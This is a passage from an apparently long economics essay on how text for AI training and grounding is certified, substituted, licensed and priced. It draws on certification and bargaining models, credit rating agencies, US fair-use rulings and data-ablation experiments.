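A rival certifier would make the pass mark unprofitable. Under the pass mark, a seller whose text is worth 0.9 keeps almost nothing. If a second certifier publishes exact scores for a fee of 0.1, that seller keeps 0.8 and switches, as does nearly everyone else whose text is worth more than 0.1. The remaining text is worth 0.05 on average, so nobody will pay 0.5 to certify it. The first certifier then has to publish scores too, and the two undercut each other until the fee approaches the cost of inspection. Lizzeri shows that competition can lead to full disclosure in this way. It need not do so when there are few certifiers. Franzoni (1999), in *Imperfect competition in certification markets*, finds that fees then depend on how concentrated the market is, unless certifiers' legal liability is too low.

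Sellers in the models so far could not choose the quality of their text, but in Albano and Lizzeri's *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001) they can. A monopoly certifier then raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers could see it for themselves. In the 1997 version, *A monopolistic market for certification*, quality is the level a monopsonist, or sole buyer, would choose.

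This example puts simple numbers into the set-up of *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013). Suppose a well-checked story is worth 1 and a careless one nothing. The reporter can make the story good with probability e, which takes effort equivalent to e²/2. If buyers could see the quality, she would choose e = 1. If they can't, and nobody certifies, she gets no reward for care and takes none. A certifier who charges a fee f for a good story leaves her 1 − f, so she chooses e = 1 − f. The certifier's income, f(1 − f), is highest at f = 0.5, where half the stories are good. The certifier then earns 0.25, and the reporter is left with 0.125 after subtracting her effort. Both are better off than without certification, but the certifier takes two thirds of the gain.

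All of these certifiers grade honestly. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, asks what would keep them honest if they could sell a top grade for a bribe. Buyers discover the fraud once they use the product and never trust the certifier again. A certifier therefore stays honest only if the fees it would lose outweigh the bribe. Strausz spreads quality evenly from 0 to 1. If inspection is free and the certifier enjoys the full value of a bribe, honesty requires

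δ ≥ (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)p],

where p is the fee and δ is how much the certifier values a dollar from the next job against a dollar today. The term (1 − 2p)p is its average honest income per job. That income is highest at a fee of 0.25, where δ must be at least 0.86. A slightly higher fee of 0.29 makes honesty easiest to sustain, at 0.85. At a fee of 0.10, the threshold rises to 0.92. It also reaches 0.92 if two certifiers share the work at a fee of 0.29, because each then has half as much future income to lose.

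Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. This conflicts with the hope that competition will bring full disclosure at low fees, because low fees make bribes tempting to the certifier. Vague certificates may help. Pollrich and Wagner show that a certifier that does not care enough about the future to stay honest with exact grades may still stay honest with coarser ones, because a seller gains less from buying a better grade. Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Optimal Quality Certification*, finds that pass-fail rules can also be the best way to encourage quality. A certifier that announced only "pass" for the weekly would therefore not necessarily be exploiting anyone.

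### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies have sold certificates for decades, with a great deal of money at stake. An agency grades the risk that a borrower will fail to repay a bond, and the borrower chooses the agency and pays its fee.

A few firms dominate credit rating. Carrier Management (2013), citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reported that the larger agencies issued 98.8% of all ratings at the end of 2007 and 96.5% at the end of 2012. The top three took about 94.7% of the industry's revenue in 2012, although ten firms held the official designation. These figures are old, and the ranking differs between markets. *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q* (Bancroft, 2026) reports that Fitch led in ratings of mortgage-backed and asset-backed securities in the second quarter of 2026, while Morningstar DBRS, which is not one of the traditional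 big three (S&P, Moody's and Fitch), gained ground in one of those two markets.

The leaders are very profitable. Moody's (2026) reported $4.1 billion of revenue from its ratings arm in 2025. The arm's adjusted operating margin was 63.6%, according to The Investing Show's *This Ratings King Just Had Record Year*, leaving about $2.6 billion after operating costs. In the second quarter of 2026 the margin reached 68.3%, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of the company's earnings call.

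Margins like these fit Lizzeri's model, in which the certifier takes most of the gain. They could also fit Strausz's, in which the certifier needs high fees to stay honest, but the record before 2008 makes that explanation hard to rely on. At the end of 2007 the leading rating agencies had nearly the whole market and much future income to lose. Yet the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed them for giving top grades to risky mortgage bonds, whose defaults helped set off the recession.

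*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) surveys several explanations. One theory is that reputation disciplines agencies only if they earn a large share of their income from simple products, and mortgage securities were complex. Another predicts inflated grades when many investors take ratings at face value. A third does not require dishonesty. Suppose that a bond deserves a score of 60, and that three agencies, each right on average, would give it 55, 60 and 65. If the borrower can consult all three and publish only one score, investors see 65. Competition makes this kind of shopping easier.

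Recent evidence on smaller agencies suggests the same. A study by American insurance regulators found that confidential grades from these agencies were notably higher on average than the regulators' own assessments, according to a press report quoted in a document from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called the research statistically unsound. The higher grades don't prove leniency, since the regulators' assessments could be wrong instead.

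Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that certification works better when sellers pay than when buyers do, despite the conflict of interest. When sellers pay, buyers can infer that a seller without a certificate probably has something to hide. They can infer nothing from a missing certificate when buyers pay, and the certifier then earns more if they stay unsure. Stahl and Strausz assume that certifiers grade truthfully, so their argument doesn't settle the matter for rating agencies.

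TRUSTe sold seals of trustworthiness to websites. Dranove and Jin cite a 2006 study by Benjamin Edelman, which found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Edelman explained that TRUSTe issued its seals without much checking, so sites with reason to worry about their image could easily buy one, while well-known sites didn't need one.

### Where text differs from bonds

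Law created part of the demand for ratings. Carrier Management recounts that in 1936 an American regulator barred banks from holding bonds below investment grade, and that in 1975 the SEC wrote ratings into its rules and accepted those of only three firms. Some buyers still set similar limits. An opinion piece in Open Banker criticises CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, for accepting only the big three agencies in several of its investment programmes.

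Nothing comparable forces developers to buy certified text. Governments are taking more interest in provenance, which *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) lists among the areas where new regulation has concentrated since 2023. But a duty to label machine-written text, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, applies to AI companies and those who publish their output, and doesn't require developers to train only on certified text.

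Developers can also sort much of the web themselves, which limits what a certifier can charge. If, in the earlier example, they can already tell helpful from harmful for 80% of the texts on offer, sellers of those texts don't need a certificate, and the most a certifier can earn falls from 0.25 per potential seller to 0.05. It earns this from text that is recent, local or hard to confirm elsewhere, which may also be expensive to inspect.

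A certifier of text would probably also have a weaker reason to be honest, because a false certificate is less likely to be noticed than the default of a top-rated bond. If only one false certificate in ten came to light, the expected loss from cheating in Strausz's example would fall to a tenth, and at a fee of 0.29 the threshold for δ would rise from 0.85 to 0.98.

The weekly might not find a certificate worth buying in any case. A bond issuer profits from a good grade because investors lend to it at lower interest rates. A newspaper profits from a certificate only if it can withhold its text from developers who don't pay. If its pages are open to crawlers, developers can use a public list of certified sites to choose which pages to take for free. Certifiers would therefore depend on the owners and network firms that control access, or on marketplaces that charge a commission of their own.

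Audit fees also weigh more heavily on small sellers. A $5,000 audit is trivial for a company that borrows $500 million, but it costs ten times the weekly's $500 annual licence. If sellers had to pay, large publishers would hold most of the certificates, and developers who treat a missing certificate as a bad sign would mark down honest small newspapers along with the fabricators. A certifier's criteria could filter out opinions in the same way.

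There are few AI developers, and the largest could afford their own inspectors. Developers could also decide together which certifiers to accept, as the pension funds do with rating agencies. That might hold fees down, but later entrants would find it hard to compete with the first certifiers chosen.

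## What is licensed text worth when developers have other sources?

A developer doesn't have to buy a particular text if another source will do, which limits what any gatekeeper can charge, whether it owns the text, certifies it or controls access to it. The most a developer will pay is the cost of its next best source plus the extra value the text offers over that source. Economists call the best a party can do without a deal its outside option.

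Suppose the weekly's stories would add $1,000 a year to what a developer earns from an assistant that answers local questions. Without a licence, the developer could pay someone $300 a year to read the school board's minutes and write summaries, which would add $800. This outside option is worth $500, so the weekly can charge at most the remaining $500. If a language model can summarize the minutes for almost nothing, the outside option rises to about $800 and the limit falls to about $200, although the stories are as good as before. Bargaining determines how close the price comes to the limit.

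### What developers can use instead

The largest substitute for licensed text is archived web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at more than 300 billion pages and probably over 100 trillion tokens, while training collections typically contain 200 billion to 20 trillion. Much of the archive is duplicate or low-quality text, but the pages from before 2022 contain very little machine-written text. Publishers also can't easily withdraw their pages. Common Crawl follows a site's robots.txt file as it stands on the day of the crawl, so a newspaper that began blocking crawlers in 2024 is still in the snapshots from 2019. Some developers choose to remove such sites anyway. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers applied recent blocks to old pages.

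Developers can also use openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gathers eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or that its owners let anyone use, change and share for any purpose. It includes research papers, court decisions, government documents, computer code, forum posts and old books. Developers disagree about which licences are open enough. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), a Dutch collection, leaves out text whose licence requires adapted versions to carry the same terms, because a court might treat a model as an adapted version. That rule would exclude Wikipedia, which the Common Pile includes. Either rule leaves little journalism, and after filtering, news sites supply only about 0.3 of the Common Pile's 1,838 gigabytes.

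Some developers own services where people write. Abbott and Marar point out in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that Meta has trained models partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts. If neighbours make the same points about bus routes on Reddit and on a public Facebook page, the Reddit thread is worth less to Meta than to a developer with no social network.

Developers can also pay people to write, so a textbook publisher can't charge much more for a set of worked chemistry problems than a chemist would charge to write new ones. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas cite Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with experts, charges for their time plus a fee, and has reached $450 million in annual recurring revenue. Paying experts only works for knowledge that people still have, so it can't replace the record of a meeting that nobody remembers.

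Finally, developers can train on text written by a model, but this risks model collapse, and some model owners restrict how their output is used. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese project avoided text from OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, because their terms of use forbid training competing models on the output or restrict how developers may release the results. The project used only models with open-source licences.

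### When courts allow copying

The closest substitute for a licensed copy is an unlicensed copy of the same text. In the United States, its legality depends on fair use. Judges decide fair use by weighing several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Three trial judges ruled on AI training in 2025.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, decided that February, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the defence. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had used Westlaw's summaries of points of law to train a legal search tool that competed with Westlaw. Bibas limited the ruling to AI systems that, like Ross's tool, do not generate text. Ross appealed, and a federal appeals court heard the case in December 2025.

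In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided on June 23, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought and cut from their bindings. He ruled that fair use did not cover the more than seven million books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries to keep, and the company later settled the piracy claim for about $3,000 a book.

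Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but on narrower grounds. The thirteen authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's model hurt the market for their books. Chhabria thought that in many cases training without permission would be unlawful, because a model could flood the market with competing works.

Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees as market harm. Chhabria reasoned that the argument is circular, since anyone who copies without paying has avoided a fee. Judge Bibas did count harm to a potential market for AI training data. Counting lost fees matters for prices because it makes unlicensed copying riskier whenever a licensing market exists.

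Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy a used book and scan it for perhaps $20. HarperCollins has licensed books at $5,000 a title, split evenly with the author, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas. The difference has to pay for other things, such as a clean digital file and protection in case another judge rules differently. Suppose a developer put the chance of losing in court at 5% and the cost of losing at $3,000 a book, as in the Anthropic settlement. Copying a book without a licence would then cost $20 plus an expected $150, far below $5,000. But American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes. If the developer expected to pay that much after losing, a chance of losing of just over 3% would justify the licence. A large part of the price of a book licence may therefore be legal insurance, and that price could change quickly as judges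 rule.

One trial judge's ruling does not bind another, and many cases are still pending. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by late March 2026. That month the White House said that it considered training fair use but that the courts should settle the question. As of November, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) still described the legal status of training as unclear.

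### Pricing text by removing it

Researchers can estimate the value of a body of text by training two otherwise identical models, one with it and one without, and comparing their test scores. The difference in scores measures the text's marginal value, because both models are trained on all the other text.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how removing websites that block AI crawlers affects a model's performance. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web collection, and removed every page whose site blocked a listed crawler in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens, mostly from large news, science and health sites. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained with the blocked sites averaged 42.5 and the one trained without them averaged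 42.8. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6.

The model trained without the blocked sites was slightly ahead only because of one test, on working out what pronouns refer to. On the other nine tests together, the model trained on those sites was ahead by about 0.3 points, which is also a tiny difference.

Much of the journalism survived the removal because other sites republish articles, so this doesn't show that journalism is worthless. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with a *New York Times* page. In the version without blocked sites, 0.267% still did, so about three quarters of the overlap remained after the newspaper's own site was removed. A publisher that blocks crawlers from its own site can't block them from copies elsewhere.

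Small models may also gain little from detailed news, because they have little room to store rare facts. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions on *Times* articles. The model trained on all the sites answered 28.9% correctly and the model trained without the blocked ones answered 27.5%, a gap of 14 questions that chance could easily produce. In the Chinese Qwen2.5 family, scores rose from 24.4% at half a billion parameters to 36.4% at seven billion, so blocked news could matter more to a model large enough to remember it. Opt-outs may also become more common. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) finds that only 1.19% to 4.03% of sites opt out, depending on which country's list of sites is used, even counting sites that block all crawlers.

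An experiment in Norway produced a much better result for publishers. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024), a study requested by the government, used the National Library's digital copies of nearly every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each of two collections. The first held 40 billion words and left out the books and newspapers that publishers control. The second held 82 billion words, including those books and newspapers and more foreign text to keep the mix of languages the same. The team trained both models for the same number of steps and tested them on 28 Norwegian tasks, including summarizing, translating and answering questions.

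The model trained with the publishers' text scored 6.73% higher on average than the model trained without it. To see which text helped, the team gave the weaker model extra training on one kind of text at a time. Newspapers raised its average by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40% but made the model's writing more varied. Some of the gain from newspapers may come from the extra training itself, which added about 16% to the original run, although the fiction model also had extra training and its average fell.

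The gain shrank almost to nothing when De la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, and continued training it on Norwegian text. They suggest that Mistral 7B had either seen so much text that more added little, or already trained on similar material, perhaps including some of the same books. If the second explanation is right, the Norwegian publishers had little new to sell because an earlier developer had already copied the same or similar text.

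Soon after hearing the results, some publishers demanded to reinterpret older agreements that had let researchers share part of their newspapers. The team withdrew its planned release, removed about a billion words of the disputed text and trained replacement models, which performed about as well. The text these publishers could withhold therefore had little value for training, even though newspapers as a whole had been valuable.

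The Norwegian and Fan results differ partly because Fan's team had more substitutes left for the text it removed. English has many outlets covering the same news and many copies of each story, and the team removed less than an eighth of the text. Norwegian has far fewer writers, and leaving out the publishers halved the collection. A publisher's text is worth more in a language with few alternatives, although a model that already knows English can make up for part of the missing text.

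### How far open text can go

Kandpal and colleagues tested how well a model does without any unlicensed text by training seven-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on the Common Pile. After one trillion tokens, Comma averaged 54.7 on eleven tests. Meta's original LLaMA, which is the same size and had a similar amount of training on largely unlicensed text, averaged 53.4. After two trillion tokens, Comma averaged 57.4, against 55.8 for Llama 2 and 58.8 for a model from DeepSeek. To reach two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to sixteen times.

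Comma's lead over LLaMA comes from the two programming tests among the eleven, and open text about programming is plentiful. On the other nine, the one-trillion-token Comma averages 58.9 and LLaMA 59.9. Comma does best on academic questions and worst on everyday situations, which the team attributes partly to a shortage of personal blogs, hobby pages and text about sports. Ordinary people write that kind of text, and no publisher could license it.

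The models in that comparison are also old. A newer one, Qwen3 8B, averaged 71.3, but it had trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its lead reflects scale as well as the choice of text. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02*. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters in the same way on 300 billion tokens from different collections. The average across eleven tests was 57% for FineWeb-Edu, 50% for the Comma collection and 47% for Common Corpus, another open collection.

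*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) combined permissively licensed text with mathematics, code and worked instructions, much of it written by models. It nearly closed the gap, reaching 56% in Nezhurina's test. Almost all of the improvement came from two tests that reward practice with instructions. On the other nine, it scored 59% against FineWeb-Edu's 64%. Model-generated text can thus replace some of what models learn from the web, mainly the habit of answering questions, but less of the rest.

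These gaps show what a developer would lose by giving up the unlicensed web, but they don't give the price of any licence, because nobody sells the whole web. Soofi S, a German and English model, offers an example closer to a real purchase. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how the model's makers used openly available data for nearly everything and licensed one commercial collection from Genios, a German press and business database. That collection made up 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase of training. *The German Commons* (2025) alone offers 154 billion tokens of open German text, so the buyers presumably wanted something other than volume.

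### Can licences replace the web?

Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar, argues that developers can't license enough text to train a general model. In a collection of trillions of tokens, any one book or post adds approximately nothing, so no developer would pay to negotiate for it. A deal makes sense only with an owner of many works, such as the magazine publisher Condé Nast, but there are few such owners and their archives are small. Sag and Peter Yu calculated that the *New York Times*, at roughly 130,000 tokens (nearly 100,000 words) a day, would need about 316,000 years to produce the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3. At that rate, everything the newspaper has published since 1851 would make up about 1/1,800 of that total. Sag adds that a collection of licensed archives would also lack the variety that a general model needs.

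Nearly all of Norway's books and most of its newspapers came to about 26 billion words from publishers, well under 1% of the amount used to train Llama 3. That text still noticeably improved a Norwegian model, so the size of a collection is a poor guide to its value.

"Approximately nothing" also applies only to one owner at a time. Suppose five newspapers report the state budget, and a developer would gain $1,000 if its model could answer questions about it. The model needs only one of the reports, so each newspaper's marginal value is zero when the other four are available, but the five together are worth $1,000. Sag's argument therefore explains why owners acting separately earn little, but it does not show that their text is worth little as a group.

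Matthew Stratton's *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers' Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (2025) argues that licensing professional writing is practical, leaving aside the billions of amateur pages. Stratton is a former lawyer for the Association of American Publishers, which has about 110 members, and one contract can cover more than 100,000 titles. Fifteen news groups account for 9.91% of the web addresses in OpenWebText, a public training collection, and 12.04% in its successor. A developer could negotiate with that many companies, and the largest developers can afford to. Stratton also notes that when developers call licensing impossible, their submissions to the Copyright Office mostly cite blog posts, forum comments and reviews.

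Counts based on OpenWebText favour news, which has more weight there than on the web at large because the dataset imitates a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Even so, Stratton and Sag are mostly answering different questions. A developer that signs 125 contracts still won't have enough text to train a leading model. If courts allowed training on the open web, the developer could add the contracted text to what it gathers there. If they forbade it, the developer would have to fall back on open text, text from its own users and commissioned writing, with losses of the kind that the Comma experiments measure.

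Stratton's reply quotes Meta's statement that training data is "highly substitutable" to show that one owner's refusal wouldn't stop a developer. That makes licensing easier to arrange, but it also implies that publishers can't charge much for text that is easy to replace. Stratton also suggests that developers describe some licences as access agreements because an established licensing market could weaken their fair-use defence. If so, the published deals are an unreliable guide to what developers would pay for training rights alone.

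### Where substitutes are weak

Abbott and Marar think substitutes are currently plentiful enough that data is not a barrier to new developers. They also say that having the right kind of data matters more than having a lot of it, which favours owners of specialized text.

Blocked medical pages showed the clearest benefit in Fan's experiments. The team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without blocked sites and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without those pages. Adding them raised its score from 61.4 to 63.0 on biomedical research questions, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set about health and science. Blocked news pages and blocked science pages each brought smaller gains on the health and science set, and news brought none on the biomedical questions. In a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total, medical text helped slightly or not at all, so specialist text may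 become more useful once a model has learned the basics.

Judges' opinions are free, and the Common Pile includes nearly seven million documents from a single archive of court decisions. A developer could pay lawyers or use a model to summarize the decisions, which limits what Westlaw could charge for its summaries. A database keeps its pricing power when its facts are hard to collect again or when it adds new entries faster than anyone else.

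Fresh news, which no archive holds, has both advantages for a while. In the earlier example, reporting a school-board meeting cost $300 and the publisher charged each of five developers $200. A developer that could send its own reporter would pay at most $300 for a licence, and five developers sharing one reporter would pay at most $60 each. But they would have to arrange this before the meeting, because afterwards only the people who attended can describe it. The publisher's advantage lasts until the board posts its minutes or another outlet repeats the facts.

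Licensed text for grounding is also harder to replace legally. The 2025 rulings for developers concerned training. A system that fetches an article and writes an answer from it makes a new copy and may repeat the article's wording. Sag regards training as fair use but thinks that such answers can contain enough quotation and close paraphrase to infringe, and that this is a reason to buy licences. Dow Jones and the *New York Times* have sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over this kind of copying. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York let publishers proceed with a claim that the AI company Cohere's summaries of their articles infringed copyright.

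Access is also valuable in itself. Sag points out that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts and could not sue a developer for infringing it, so its deals with Google and OpenAI seem to be mainly about access. An official feed is more reliable than a crawler, which can break when a site changes its layout, and it avoids claims that the developer broke the site's terms of use. Paying may be the only dependable way to get text behind a paywall.

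Even for grounding, the price depends on how many other publishers have the story. Sag describes asking Claude why a court had not made Google sell its Chrome browser, and getting a summary drawn from about a dozen news sources. Losing any one of them would hardly have changed the answer. Only the weekly might have covered the closing of the town's school, but far fewer people will ask about that.

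## How is the value of a licence split between buyer and seller?

A developer's alternatives cap the price of a licence. The floor is what the owner loses by granting it, such as subscribers who will ask a chatbot instead. Any price between the two leaves both sides better off than no deal, and economists usually describe where it settles with one number, the seller's bargaining strength:

p = L + s(G − L)

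Here p is the price, L is the seller's loss from licensing, and G is the buyer's gain over its outside option. The seller's bargaining strength, s, runs from 0, when the buyer keeps the whole difference between G and L, to 1, when the seller does.

In the earlier example, G for the weekly's stories was $500 a year. Suppose that chatbot answers would cost the weekly $100 in lost subscriptions. The price is $300 if the two sides are equally strong, and $180 if s is one fifth. Once cheap machine-written summaries of the board's minutes cut G to $200, the price at equal strength falls to $150, although the editor bargains as hard as before.

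The rule comes from a problem that the mathematician John Nash posed in 1950. In the version that allows for unequal strength, the price maximizes (p − L)^s × (G − p)^(1 − s), which weights each side's gain by its strength. Strength is largely the ability to wait. A developer with a hundred other sources can ignore the weekly's emails for a year, while the weekly has to pay its staff every month. A credible threat to sue raises G instead, because copying without a licence becomes riskier. Few owners can afford to make that threat. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) describes data producers as choosing between costly litigation and staying out of the market.

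Nobody observes s directly, so estimates of a fair price depend heavily on the value assumed for it. In *Paying for News*, Holder, Mateen and colleagues (2023) used bargaining theory to estimate what Google and Facebook would owe American publishers for news in search results and social media posts. They assumed a 50–50 split of the income and arrived at as much as $14 billion a year, according to Deseret News' *New study says Google and Facebook owe U.S. news outlets $14B* (2023). Assuming a 25% share for publishers would have given $7 billion.

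### Archives that can replace one another

Suppose three newspaper archives cover the same region, and licensing them costs their owners nothing. Any one archive is worth 50 to a developer, any two are worth 75, and all three are worth 87.5, because each new archive answers half of the questions that the others leave unanswered.

If the owners sell separately, each has to bargain as if it were the last to sign, because the developer can still use the other two archives. Two archives are worth 75 to the developer and all three are worth 87.5, so no owner can get more than 12.5. Together the owners collect at most 37.5, and the developer keeps at least 50. If they sell only as a block, the developer gets no archives without a deal, so they can ask for up to 87.5. A block with a bargaining strength of 0.43 would earn about as much as three separate owners with a strength of 1.

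Sellers do worse when there are more owners. Ten archives on the same pattern would be worth 99.9 together, but the tenth would add only 0.1. Ten separate owners could therefore charge only about 0.1 each, or about 1 in total.

*Data brokers co-opetition* (Gu, Madio and Reggiani, 2021) analyses two firms that sell consumer data. It proves that when their datasets overlap, each firm's price equals the value its data adds to the other's, minus the buyer's cost of combining them. Both prices fall by that cost, so the buyer saves twice what it spends on combining the data. For example, if two archives are worth 50 each to a developer and 75 together, and combining them costs 5, each seller gets 20. The developer keeps 30, compared with 25 if combining them were free.

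Whether archives overlap also depends on what the buyer already has. Suppose one newspaper covers the school board and the town council, and another covers the council and the police. A developer that already has the board's minutes and the police reports needs only the council coverage. Both newspapers sell that, so in Gu's model competition drives its price to zero. A developer that already has the council coverage would want the school board coverage from one newspaper and the police coverage from the other, and would pay both.

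National and international news overlaps a great deal. Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, broke 7,553 web pages about the war between Iran and the United States into items, each a fact or a comment, and had a model answer 1,974 search queries from them. On average, 22.4 publishers had carried each news fact that the answers cited, and only 27.2% of the cited items came from a single publisher. But 86.2% of the cited items appeared only once among the articles the system had fetched for that query. An editor who sees the newspaper's name under an answer could therefore conclude that the answer depended on it, even if twenty others could have supplied the same fact. Commentary overlapped less than news. The war was also heavily covered, so the figures for a town's school board would look very different.

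Overlap between archives can lower the least a seller will accept as well as the most a buyer will pay. If a chatbot can answer local questions from two rival archives, the third newspaper loses those readers whether or not it signs. Its loss from licensing is then zero, so it should accept almost any payment. *The Economics of Data Externalities* (Ichihashi, 2021) finds the same effect with personal data, in a model where the buyer sets the prices and people are worse off the more it learns. When each person's data reveals only what the rest of the group's data already does, the buyer gets all of it for free. When the data is useless unless complete, the buyer has to compensate each person for the harm.

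Sellers of overlapping text therefore have the most to gain from joining forces. Workers can also join forces inside a company. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute the 25% share of licensing revenue that journalists at *Le Monde* receive to union leverage. But a block of rival owners can easily break up. Suppose the three archives together ask for 87.5 and plan to take about 29 each. One owner can quietly offer its own archive for 40, and the developer will accept, because it gains 10 from that deal and nothing from the block's. The other two can then get at most 37.5 between them. To prevent this, the members have to give up the right to sell alone.

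### When the developer needs every piece

If the three archives are instead worth 87.5 together and nothing if any one is missing, each owner can hold out for nearly the whole value. If two have already sold for 10 each, the third can ask for almost 87.5, because the developer has already spent the 20 and the first two archives are worthless without the third. A careful developer would make each contract conditional on the others, which limits the total to 87.5 but doesn't settle how the sellers and the developer split it. In Gu's model, the sellers leave the buyer with nothing, and many different divisions between them are stable. If each seller insists on 40, their demands total 120 and there is no deal.

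News archives seldom fit this case, because a model works well enough without any one of them. The parties that control the use of a single text fit it better. To rely on the school-board story, a developer might need the publisher's licence, a network firm's permission to fetch the page and a certifier's report, and would need all three.

Suppose developers value the certified story at amounts spread evenly from 0 to 100, and three gatekeepers each set their own fee. Each does best to charge 25, given what the others charge. The total is 75, a quarter of developers buy, and the gatekeepers together collect 18.75 per potential buyer. A single firm in all three roles would charge 50, sell to half of the developers and collect 25 per potential buyer. The separate gatekeepers charge more in total and earn less because each ignores the sales the others lose when it raises its fee. Economists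 call this the Cournot effect.

Negotiation may solve the problem of stacked fees. *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* finds that when a producer needs several owners' inputs together and bargains directly with each owner, they reach the outcome that maximizes joint profit. Stacked fees are therefore a bigger danger at automatic gates, where a crawler pays the posted price or leaves, than in negotiated contracts.

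An owner can also suddenly stop being indispensable. Mobius and colleagues tested a payment rule that rewards publishers an answer could not do without, and judged it less robust than the alternatives. If a second outlet reports a fact, the publisher that was its only source loses most of the reward. The rule also encourages publishers to make claims that nobody else will make, whether or not they are true.

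### When one developer does most of the buying

In the examples so far, sellers set their prices. In a monopsony, a sole or dominant buyer can set them instead. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models one AI firm that buys text from many writers. Each writer's text is an imperfect guess at the best answer to a user's question. Some errors are the writer's own, and effort reduces them. Others come from conventions or prejudices that writers share, which imitators follow closely and original writers hardly follow at all. The firm offers each writer a price per unit of effort and earns more as its combined estimate of the best answer becomes more accurate.

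Suppose an original writer's cost for h units of effort is h²/2, and each unit adds 1 to the firm's revenue. The best level for society is h = 1, where a little more effort would cost as much as it adds. At a price of p per unit she supplies h = p, so the firm pays h² and keeps h − h². That is highest at h = ½, so the firm offers a price of ½. It earns 0.25 and she earns 0.125 after subtracting the cost of her effort, for a total of 0.375, compared with 0.5 at h = 1. The firm would get more work at a higher price, but it would have to pay that price for all of her work, not only the extra.

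Imitators repeat one another's errors, so once there are many of them, further effort adds little. In a very large group, the value of an extra unit of effort is inversely proportional to the square of total effort. The firm again buys less effort than would be best for society, but it stops cutting at 21% below that level, where an extra unit is worth 59% more and further cuts would be unprofitable.

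Imitators in such a group therefore supply 79% of the best level, and original writers about 50%. Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". It arises because society would want much more work from original writers, and doesn't mean that they earn less per unit of effort.

These results depend on having one buyer, but several developers buy text. A writer can sell the same work to all of them, because text is nonrival. Competition between buyers may still do little to raise the price of each copy. *Competing Data Intermediaries* (Ichihashi 2019) studies firms that collect personal data and resell it. If these firms paid well, people would sell the same data to several of them, which would push down the resale price, so none of the firms offers much. Marketplaces that resell the same newspaper's text could face the same problem.

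Dai and colleagues also describe a problem that develops over time, which they call the "curse of precision". As an AI model improves, imitators rely on it more and their texts share more errors, so each extra text from them is worth less. The firm can't tell imitators from original writers when it buys in bulk, so it pays both the same price. If an original text is worth 1 to the firm and imitators' texts add almost nothing, that price can't exceed the original writers' share of all sellers. When nine in ten sellers are imitators, the firm pays at most 0.1, and original writers with better options leave.

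If all of them leave, accuracy stops rising however much text the firm buys. With the other quantities in the formula set to 1, the ceiling on accuracy is 1 when writers ignore AI, 0.62 when shared errors grow in step with the model's accuracy, and 0.33 when they grow six times as fast. The firm is buying fresh text from people throughout, unlike in model collapse.

The trap depends on two strong assumptions, that the firm looks only at immediate profit and that it pays everyone the same. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that original writers need not leave if the firm can pay them separately. A certifier that could reliably identify original work might therefore be worth paying, even if nobody doubted the text's accuracy.

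Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, also finds that the best suppliers leave first, but for a different reason. In his model, publishers choose whether to block a search engine that answers questions itself. Blocking has a fixed cost but lets a publisher earn money in other ways, such as subscriptions, and better publishers earn more from these. Suppose the highest-quality publisher would earn 1 from full search traffic and 0.6 from the alternatives, and blocking costs 0.2. Nobody blocks the engine until it keeps 60% of a page's value for itself. At 80%, every publisher in the upper half of the quality range blocks it. Publishers in the lower half cannot credibly threaten to block even then, because they would lose money by doing so.

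### An intermediary for writers

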